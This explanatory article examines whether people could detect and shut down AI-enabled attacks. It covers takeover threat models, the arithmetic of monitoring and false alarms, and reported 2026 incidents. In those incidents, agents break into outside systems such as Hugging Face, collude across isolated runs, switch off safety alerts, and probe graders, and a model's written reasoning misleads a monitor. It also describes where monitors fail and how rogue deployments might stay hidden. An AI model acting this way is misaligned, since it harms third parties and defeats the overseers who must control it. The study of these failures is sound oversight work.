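# Human oversight as a limit on AI-enabled attacks: detection, shutdown and public alarm

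## The argument that people would notice and stop a dangerous AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does, judge whether it is acceptable, and intervene when it is not. The organisation that runs a system, its operator, can normally switch it off. This is the basis for one of the most common replies to warnings about AI catastrophe, which is that somebody would notice the danger and shut the system down, and that people would then be too alarmed to let it happen again.

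The warnings concern AI-enabled attacks, meaning serious, deliberate harm that an AI system does on its own, or that people do with its help and could not have done as well without it. Many of the warnings involve agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to complete multi-step tasks with little human input, so they can do a lot of work between human checks.

The argument that people would stop a dangerous AI is about as old as the worry that machines could take over. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces the worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day rule the world, and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned the public in 1951 to expect intelligent machines to "take control" eventually. In a BBC radio talk that same year, Turing also imagined people keeping thinking machines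 subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He made the remark only in passing, and he thought the human species would feel humbled even if this worked.

Since then the remedy has become an argument in its own right. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and place it among the three objections they believe critics of the existential-risk debate raise most often. (By existential risk they mainly mean the risk of human extinction.) These objections appear in popular media, in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, but academics have rarely examined them. Swoboda and colleagues therefore restate each one as premises and a conclusion, without attributing that version to any particular critic, and then assess whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows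 from them.

### Five premises and two processes

The everyday version of the argument, the one about noticing and pulling the plug, comes apart in the same way. It needs five premises:

1. An attack leaves signs that people could see.
2. Someone does see them, in time, and understands what they mean.
3. People can identify the system responsible and stop it.
4. Stopping the system stops the harm.
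5. The alarm that follows makes a second attempt harder.

Someone who says "we'd just switch it off" is usually thinking of the third premise and assuming the other four. The fourth is probably the easiest to miss. Switching off a computer stops whatever it is doing, but a letter already in the post will still be delivered.

Premises 1 to 4 describe a fast process, in which engineers, security staff and sometimes officials have to end an attack under way within minutes, hours or days. Premise 5 describes a slow process, in which alarm spreads and, over months or years, governments change rules and companies change defences before the next attack. Success in one doesn't ensure success in the other, though people often treat them as the same process. If the first attack does irreparable damage on a large enough scale, the slow process starts too late to matter. And if the fast process works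 very well, it may leave little for anyone to be alarmed about, because an incident that a company stops in the first ten minutes is recorded in a log but doesn't make the news.

Optimists about the slow process hope for a "warning shot", a limited, visible failure that could lead people to act before a larger one. If a hostile system attacks too early and loses, defenders learn its method and can watch for it. Money and researchers also move into safety work, which makes the next system less likely to be hostile. Some sceptics expect early failures of this kind, because a system that waits risks being overtaken by a rival with different goals.

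Whether that is reassuring depends on whether defences improve faster than AI systems do. If they do, each new attempt is less likely to succeed. Otherwise, stopping a weak system is poor evidence that people could stop the next one, and developers who see that no catastrophe followed will presumably go on building stronger systems.

### The timing condition

The fast process also has a deadline. Four steps take time: noticing that something is wrong; tracing it, which means establishing that an AI system caused the event, which system it was and who runs it; deciding what to do; and stopping the system. Their sum is the response time. The time to harm runs from the attack's first detectable act to damage that nobody can undo. People win if

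notice + trace + decide + stop < time to harm.

A kitchen fire shows how this works (the numbers are invented). A pan catches fire at night, and in five minutes the kitchen will be past saving. The smoke alarm wakes someone after two minutes. Finding the fire takes half a minute, choosing between the fire blanket and the front door takes a minute, and smothering the flames takes another. That makes four and a half minutes, and the kitchen survives. But if the alarm also goes off whenever anyone makes toast, the sleeper, used to false alarms, takes an extra minute to get up. The total is then five and a half minutes and the kitchen is lost, even though the alarm and blanket worked and the sleeper chose sensibly. Building codes and fire inspections are part of the slow process, because they come later and protect other people's kitchens.

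Because the times for each step add up, faster detection helps only if the minutes it saves aren't lost to a longer discussion about what to do. The way one step is done can also make another easier or harder. An operator that spots trouble in its own agent's records has almost nothing to trace. If an operator can't tell which of a thousand agents is to blame, it can stop all of them, which skips the tracing but makes the decision harder because it also halts a lot of legitimate work.

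The time to harm runs from the first act that anyone could detect to the moment the damage becomes permanent. If the first detectable event is the damage itself, the time to harm is zero and the first premise fails. When damage becomes permanent varies a great deal with the kind of attack. A bank can sometimes recover a fraudulent payment days later, but with a contagious disease, the outcome may be beyond anyone's control before the first patient feels ill.

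People who handle incidents for a living already doubt that humans can respond in time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and some of them warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A security company's co-founder, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, lists delays in 2026 of 72 days, 84 days and about four months before somebody detected, reported or confirmed what an agent had done. These figures come from an opinion piece by someone who sells security, and a late notice to a victim does not necessarily mean a late shutdown. Even so, the delays lasted months, while the workshop warning was about events too fast for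 a human to follow.

### Misuse, overstepping and a system's own aims

Which premise fails first depends a lot on who or what is behind the harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) divides the causes of AI catastrophe into intentional (such as malicious use), structural, accidental and internal (rogue AI). Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. To assess whether people could step in, it is enough to distinguish a person who misuses a system, an agent that oversteps its task, and a system that pursues its own aims.

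Misuse mainly challenges premises 3 and 4. Swoboda and colleagues describe biological and chemical weapons as the particular concern, because AI could reduce the expertise needed for an attack and so increase the number of possible attackers. An attacker has good reason to hide and may make requests that look much like those of honest users. Tracing then has to lead to a person, whom the police can arrest but no operator can switch off, and who may already have got what they wanted from the system. If the attacker uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer cannot shut it down either.

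The United States now has an official definition of overstepping by AI agents. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling an "SI control incident". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that SI stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order tells federal agencies to write in place of "artificial intelligence". Agencies use the term regardless of how capable the system is. According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set to define the task or maintain human oversight. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

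According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, an agent's action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. If an agent obeys hidden instructions that an outsider planted in material it reads, the agencies treat the result as instructed. The National Law Review distinguishes a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, from a control incident, in which the AI system is the source. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into someone else's network without being told to.

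The optimists' argument is strongest in this case, at least when the agent still runs on its operator's own computers, because the operator has the records and can shut the agent down. Premise 2 is the difficulty, because an agent's ordinary activity produces many records, and a person or monitoring software has to pick out the few that matter. That also requires someone to have written down beforehand what the agent was and wasn't allowed to do.

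A system with aims of its own strains every premise at once. Writers on the subject usually speak of loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to get it back. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, list loss of control under malfunctions, separately from malicious use. Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning that typically leads to this fear, and its order is worth following:

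- People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a system, so it may end up with a goal they didn't intend.
- Whatever the goal is, staying in operation and acquiring resources will help to reach it.
- The system's abilities may grow quickly, particularly if it can improve itself.
- People discover that it isn't doing what they meant, try to correct it or shut it down, and meet resistance.
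- If by then it far exceeds humans in planning and persuasion, regaining control becomes virtually impossible.

This scenario does include a checkpoint where people notice the danger, but it comes at the fourth step, when the system already has a reason to resist and perhaps the means. A defender of the checkpoints argument therefore has to show that signs would appear earlier, while the system is still weak, and that people would act on those signs even though they might look like an ordinary software fault.

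Premise 5 also works differently when the attacker is an AI. Alarm works against human attackers partly by giving them more to fear. But *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical exchange about how humanity might survive advanced AI, points out that deterrence requires the two sides to be somewhat comparable in power. That assumption starts to fail when the opponent is superintelligent. The objection has less force against a system that is only somewhat better than people at some things, because the possibility of being switched off is still a serious obstacle for it.

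### Whether an attacker could stay hidden

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has made one of the most concrete cases for the sceptics. In a discussion beneath his essay, he supposes that a hostile AI has a trillion dollars and can do the work of a million people, and asks how it would build an army that could defeat civilisation. He argues that a large factory would need a permit almost anywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would figure out what they were building, and some of them would tell the government. A remote island would first need a port and an airport, which might take years to build, and the US government would probably spot the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee concludes that anyone who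 tries is "going to get noticed and stopped long before it becomes a global threat".

Lee's argument is strong because it doesn't rely on anybody being especially vigilant. Permits, payrolls and shipping produce signs of such a project even though they exist for other reasons. On the timing condition, Lee claims that physical projects on this scale would take years to cause harm, which leaves room for even a slow response. The argument's weakness is its assumption that the attacker needs an army. Readers objected that an AI could earn money online and pay people to act for it, or could misuse automated systems whose directions millions of people already follow. Lee accepts that a superintelligent system might think of something he cannot. He also accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned on them, and his answer is to keep it out of weapons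 and other key infrastructure.

A sceptical article in Scientific American makes the more general argument that every doomsday scenario depends on a long series of conditions, and that if any one of them fails there is no doomsday. That's true of any single scenario. But stopping an attack also depends on a series of conditions, since the first four premises must all hold for the same attack, and then hold again for the next one. The number of conditions on each side matters less than how likely they are to hold and whether an attacker who fails by one route can try another.

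The best-known reply comes from Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He sets aside why AI systems would attack and asks what would happen if they all did so together. He does not assume that any of them is cleverer than a capable person. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever has trained one already has enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6 per cent of a world working-age population of five billion. The result depends on those two assumptions, which Karnofsky took from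 a forecasting report and simplified.

Karnofsky concedes in Cold Takes that people could make things harder for the AIs by unplugging them, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. He argues that a population of hundreds of millions of AIs would probably find some way to secure itself against shutdown, possibly with help from human allies. Lee read this essay and objected mainly to its claim that the AIs would go on to develop enough military technology to overpower everyone. So the two disagree most about premise 1. Lee pictures an arms programme that needs building sites and a workforce, whereas Karnofsky pictures AI workers that companies have deliberately placed throughout the economy, and whose preparations would look like business as usual from outside.

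Karnofsky also considers the hope that early warnings would let people stop the danger in time. He expects some warnings, but he compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, where there are signs beforehand and yet people start fighting quite suddenly, once they see a chance of winning together. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a civil war divides a population whose members want different things, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover. That ought to make it easier to unite against one. One of Lee's readers expected political enemies to forget their quarrel at the first sign of a hostile AI. Humanity's record on other shared problems makes such unity hard to count on.

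### Whether people would pull the plug

Even when everyone can see a threat, people must still decide to stop it and then do so. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* addresses these two steps. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit whose main aim at present is to persuade humanity to stop before AI systems become too powerful to control, though the essay appeared in a series in which each author speaks only for themselves. The essay describes "We can just shut it down" as a fabricated option. It accepts that servers have switches, but argues that it is a mistake to treat something people could do as something they will do, much as it would be a mistake for a bank to plan its security around the possibility that hackers might choose to leave it alone.

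Competition could weaken human oversight well before any emergency. Suppose two investment firms have equally good trading systems. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, and the other simply does what its system recommends. Once the systems reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades each day. By this reasoning, even if no machine does anything hostile, the most capable and most worrying system ends up running the things that people would find hardest to switch off. For example, a hospital that saves a hundred lives a week, adopts AI and then saves two hundred cannot go back without appearing to kill a hundred patients a week.

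The essay gives an example from 1931, when the US government briefly considered cutting all electric power in the country for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics protested that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and President Hoover settled for one minute of voluntarily dimmed lights. A tribute is a much weaker reason than self-defence, as MIRI's author admits. But self-defence motivates only people who believe in the threat, and cutting the power would hurt everyone. By the essay's figures, the blackout that hit New York in 2003 lasted 29 hours and led to as many as 90 deaths, and some 700 people died when the Texas grid failed in 2021. A leader who proposed a deliberate blackout would need a great deal of trust from many people, including rival governments.

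How far this undermines the argument depends on how much has to be shut down. The Edison story is about a whole country's electricity, and the essay's other thought experiment is about closing the entire internet for three days. A company with one misbehaving agent can shut it down without anyone else's consent, losing some computing time and perhaps missing a deadline. An intermediate case is a system that thousands of businesses depend on, run by a company that isn't yet sure anything is wrong. Deciding whether to shut that system down could easily take longer than the other three steps combined.

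Lee and the MIRI author are closer on this than their conclusions suggest. Lee wants to keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure but grants that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do it. The MIRI author expects that people won't try, because they gain so much by handing control to AI.

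## How developers notice that a system is misbehaving

Someone has to notice that a system is misbehaving before anyone can discuss switching it off. A developer that runs an agent on its own computers normally has a record of the agent's commands, and often of its written reasoning, but these records are much too long for people to read. So the first monitor (the software or person that watches a system and raises alerts) is nearly always software, often another AI model, and people mainly see what it flags.

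Whether monitoring works depends on three quantities. Coverage is the share of a system's activity that any monitor checks. The detection rate is the share of bad acts within that activity that raise an alert. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that also raises an alert.

A developer's chance of receiving an alert about a bad act is its monitoring coverage multiplied by the detection rate. If monitors cover 80 per cent of activity and catch 90 per cent of the bad acts in it (invented figures), 72 per cent of bad acts raise an alert. This calculation assumes that bad acts are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity, but some of the worst in 2026 happened in unmonitored activity. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but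 not the cybersecurity evaluations from which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also ran its cybersecurity evaluations without the monitoring it uses on released models.

Both companies left out safeguards that interrupt the model because these evaluations measure how good it is at breaking into computers, and interruptions spoil the measurement. False alarms were another reason. Anthropic later tested the filters that block hacking requests in its released models on three of the incidents, and they would have stopped all three. It doesn't use these filters in cybersecurity evaluations because the models are told to hack there, so the filters raise too many false alarms.

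### Six runs in 141,006

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found six runs in which a model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

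Suppose that a monitor had watched all 141,006 runs, caught all six bad ones and given a false alarm on just 0.1 per cent of the rest. That would be an excellent monitor. It would still have raised 141 false alarms along with the six real ones, making 147 alerts, of which 4 per cent were real. The general rule is

share of alerts that are real = (detection rate × bad runs) ÷ (detection rate × bad runs + false alarm rate × harmless runs).

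Here the harmless runs outnumber the bad ones by 23,500 to one, so the false alarm rate largely determines the answer. With the detection rate held at 100 per cent, it works out like this:

| False alarm rate | Alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,416 | 0.4 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 147 | 4 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 20 | 30 per cent |

The detection rate, by contrast, hardly affects the number of alerts. A monitor that missed half of the bad runs would raise 144 alerts instead of 147, and the people reading them could not tell from the queue that three attacks were missing.

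Reviewing the 147 alerts would be dispiriting work. At 20 minutes each, they would take 49 hours, and if they arrived in random order, the reader would on average get through about 20 false alarms before reaching a real one. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 96 per cent of the time. Even a conscientious reader could start to skim, and could then miss real attacks even though the monitor flags every one. The company could make the monitor less sensitive, which would shorten the queue, but the monitor would probably miss more attacks.

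Counting whole runs also understates the problem. Anthropic's incident runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one included more than 2,000 actions. A monitor that checks each action has many chances to catch a bad run, but if it gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of actions, it will raise about two false alarms in every harmless run of 2,000 actions.

Anthropic found its six runs by searching for them afterwards, not through live monitoring. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, about three months before anyone looked.

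Even then the search was incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators, Anthropic came across a set that its first search had not covered. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then ran a much larger search, of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, which was more than any team of people could have read. A Claude model reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The incidents involved seven runs, about one for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts.

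Developers usually cope with events this rare by checking in stages. Suppose a slower, more careful monitor checks the same 147 alerts, discarding 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeping 95 per cent of the real ones. People would then receive about seven alerts, roughly 80 per cent of them real. OpenAI's current system works on this principle. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that the company sets its first screen to miss as little as possible and accepts more false alarms in return. OpenAI also sends a random 5 per cent of unflagged activity to the next stage, which gives it some chance of discovering what the first screen misses.

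The calculation for using monitors in stages holds only if the monitors make different mistakes. If the same thing misleads both, the careful monitor discards the real alert along with the false ones, so no person sees it.

### Alerts that people read and set aside

A real alert can reach a person and still do little good. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff investigated, linked the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run. That advice may have seemed reasonable because a hacking test should produce suspicious network activity, and most alerts about such tests are presumably harmless.

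Even earlier, in late May, another team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents exchanged notes, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. But the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the episode as a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Some OpenAI employees had noticed the signs, but the company lacked a way to bring their observations together in front of somebody who could see the pattern, which better detection software alone doesn't provide.

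OpenAI has since connected its monitors to a system that aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

### Replaying the July records

In October 2026 OpenAI published a test of whether its expanded monitoring would have done better. Business Today reports that the company replayed the recorded activity of the July agents with its new safeguards in place. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents.

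If so, the timing condition seems easily met. Noticing would have taken half an hour, and the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers, so most of the remaining 30 hours would have been left to decide what to do and stop the agents.

However, a test made with hindsight is weaker evidence than a live catch, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like. In August, OpenAI wrote that for its review of old records, it had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. If any of that tuning carried over to the monitors in the replay, the result partly measures how well OpenAI has learned to detect this one attack, and the next may look different. A single success is also weak evidence that a monitor is reliable, since one that catches only half of attacks could easily produce it.

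A replay also omits some conditions of live use. The published result gives the time of the correct alert but not how many false alerts there would have been alongside it. People may read a correct alert and let the run continue, as the June episode showed. Recorded agents cannot change their behaviour in response to a monitor. Diario TI adds that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent validation.

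According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the outside internet early on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers. If "more than 30 hours" means close to 30, the replay's count starts from a later escape, and agents had already been reaching the internet for more than a day when the alert came.

Still, OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour weren't running on these evaluations at all, so turning them on was a large improvement almost regardless of their detection rate. This conclusion from the replay doesn't depend much on hindsight. The one live result is better evidence, because nobody knew beforehand what the model would do. When a model in a September training run got onto the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But a company can only report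 the escapes it noticed, so a handful of quick catches can't establish how many it missed.

### Reading what the agent writes

Many monitors read an agent's chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working out what to do next. This text is useful because actions are often ambiguous. An agent that opens a file of passwords may be fixing a login fault or planning a theft, and its reasoning may show which. OpenAI found that when the July agents tried to trick the software that graded their work, they were highly explicit about it in their reasoning.

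METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, has tested this kind of monitoring. It gave agents a side task alongside an ordinary one, and had another model review their actions and flag any agent pursuing something other than the ordinary task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that accuracy depended on the relative strength of the model doing the task and the model watching it. This is awkward for a company testing its most capable model, because it has no stronger one to use as the monitor. METR also measured the effect of letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning.

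One of the incidents at Anthropic suggests that a model's written reasoning can make its misbehaviour harder to detect. A model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote that its surroundings were a simulation. Anthropic later ran the transcript through a monitor that reads records after the event. When the monitor could see the model's reasoning, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

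In another of the incidents, however, the monitor needed to see the reasoning. An internal research model eventually wrote that it had reached a real system and caused harm, and the same monitor flagged the incident because of that admission. It would not have flagged the actions alone. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and respond if either version raised an alert. This would catch more misbehavior but also produce more false alarms to review.

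In July Anthropic stated that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It has since said that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. In follow-up experiments, its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

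All this has made written reasoning a less dependable source than it seemed, but the companies still rely on it heavily. In August OpenAI made it compulsory to monitor this reasoning whenever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation. Yet when OpenAI published a set of tests for how well monitors can use such reasoning, it treated whether the method "can remain a reliable safety layer" as an open question. Anthropic did find less of this slanted reasoning in its newest models than in Mythos 5, but it could not identify a single cause for the problem, and it says that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance.

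### How hard the company looks

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own systems. The broadest outside assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at means (what the agents were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would let them succeed).

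According to METR, whether a company notices misbehaving agents depends on how closely it looks. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary of METR's findings, lists three levels of scrutiny. Agents could deceive a user who only glanced at their output. Routine security and automated alerts were near the limit of what they could get past, though this was quite uncertain. They could not get past an active investigation, in which staff audit logs and computing use and interview people, because they could not falsify many separate records without making mistakes. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not hide one of significant scale from an active investigation or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

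This supports premise 2 fairly well, provided that something prompts the investigation. Companies investigate when they suspect a problem, and the suspicion normally has to come from routine monitoring, the level at which METR was least sure. Anthropic's incidents were not rogue deployments, but they show how long detection can take. Claude did not try to hide what it had done, and the evidence was in the company's own records, but months passed before anybody went through them.

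METR acknowledges that a company could have withdrawn from the exercise without the public knowing, at any point before approving the release of its unpublished information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. To preserve its working relationships, METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its findings. If these arrangements biased the report, they seem more likely to have hidden unfavorable information than favorable information.

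The findings also date quickly. They apply to agents in use in February and March 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

In the meantime, METR has published a narrower follow-up with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. CNA reports that, by the researchers' estimate, only about 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on models at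 least as strong as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring.

Those findings concern the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the visit. The company says it has since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not checked. It also says it now monitors all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and every evaluation and run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders have little evidence for judging these claims, because the two organisations gave their 61-page report to OpenAI and the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive material from that summary, and the researchers could not reveal what it removed.

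In October OpenAI also disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and switched off alerts in one of its monitoring systems. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that the company has no satisfying explanation yet and is assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. If they do, misbehaviour will tend to occur in unmonitored activity, and even a company that monitors 94 per cent of activity would catch much less than 94 per cent of the misbehaviour.

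## How victims and governments discover an attack and trace it to an AI

If a company misses what its own agent is doing, the next people who could notice are the ones the agent harms. They have far less evidence than the company, which can read the agent's commands and often its reasoning. A victim sees a strange login, a missing file or a server that has stopped responding, and a criminal, a careless employee or a faulty program could have caused any of these.

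A victim who notices the damage can change its passwords, disconnect a server and repair the weakness that let the intruder in, all without knowing who the intruder was. These steps protect only that victim. The AI system behind the attack keeps running and can attack others, and normally only its operator can switch it off. To do that, the operator has to know that the attack came from one of its own systems, and which one. A victim who knows only that an AI was involved doesn't know which operator to contact.

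Tracing an attack to an AI agent and its operator takes five steps. The victim detects the intrusion, preserves the records of it, works out from the records that an agent was responsible, finds the agent's operator, and asks the operator to confirm that its agent carried out the attack. Security staff have done the first two for decades. Recognising an agent is newer work, and the clues tend to be indirect, such as the speed and number of actions. Finding the operator can be harder still, because an intruder's address may lead only to a rented server or to an earlier victim. Even when the victim reaches the operator, the operator may not know whether its agent was responsible.

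### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into, went through all five steps in July 2026. This is the best-documented case so far, and it went better than a victim could normally expect, partly through luck.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July, according to a summary by the blogger Dubach. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the agents had probably been inside for about two days before anyone noticed. Software detected the intrusion from a combination of security signals, which Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week,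 which suggests that the weekend may have slowed the company down.

Hugging Face then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. It used AI to reconstruct the order of events and work out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and it estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the requests, because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whether an investigator or an attacker submits it. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and it now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

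The log was also unusually informative. In a later technical timeline, Hugging Face said it had reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs the agents left on a code sandbox, a temporary computer for running programs. The earliest action dates from 9 July, two days before the agents got into the production systems. Other victims can't count on finding such logs. If the attacker had deleted them, Hugging Face would have had only the traces on its own servers, which would presumably have shown much less of the preparation.

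By 16 July Hugging Face had worked out that it was dealing with autonomous agents, because it had seen many thousands of small actions spread across many short-lived machines. It didn't know which model was behind the agents, or whether the attacker was using a company's hosted model or an open-weight one. It reported the intrusion to the police and told the public what it had found. Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

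On 17 July, after reading the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. As a customer, it wanted to know whether the intruder had affected any of its data. Records of the attack had by then been on OpenAI's own computers for days.

Two days later, on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own research systems. The staff who investigated saw nothing to connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this reply as the moment when OpenAI understood what had happened. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, OpenAI as its source and Hugging Face as its target. OpenAI announced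 the incident the next day.

OpenAI's technical report shows that the victim, Hugging Face, had come close to tracing the attack. Hugging Face told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found the name or what it made of it. The name alone would have been weak evidence, since attackers often work through other people's machines. It became convincing only once someone at OpenAI could match it with records that no outsider had.

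The match also depended on chance. The alert of 19 July went off because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, not because of the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company would have had no particular reason to look that weekend, and Hugging Face might have waited much longer for an answer.

Measured against the timing condition, tracing took too long to limit the damage. Nine days passed between the agents' entry and OpenAI's discovery that they were its own, and for the last seven of those days Hugging Face had already shut them out. The victim saved itself without knowing whom it was fighting. That was good enough here because the damage was limited and Hugging Face could rebuild the affected machines. If the agents had done something irreversible on the first day, the eventual answer would have been useful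 only to investigators. (OpenAI's later replay of the records suggests that better monitoring could have raised the alarm before the break-in, in which case Hugging Face would have had nothing to trace.)

### What the operator's records added

Five weeks later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It reported on six days they spent at OpenAI on behalf of METR, though Greenblatt came from Redwood Research. This investigation was separate from the two organisations' review of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the agents' reasoning.

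They established from these that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been communicating, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face had described a swarm in its disclosure but had not given the number of agents. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in the same set of experiments, so even after it knew that its agents were responsible, it had to work out which ones had taken part.

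The records also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. OpenAI had at first said its models were trying to solve the test they had been set, and journalists took this to mean that they were looking for the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the software that graded them worked. Such a motive is very hard for a victim to detect. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be finding out what it could do. That was a good guess from behaviour alone, but a spy looking around before a theft might behave in the same way.

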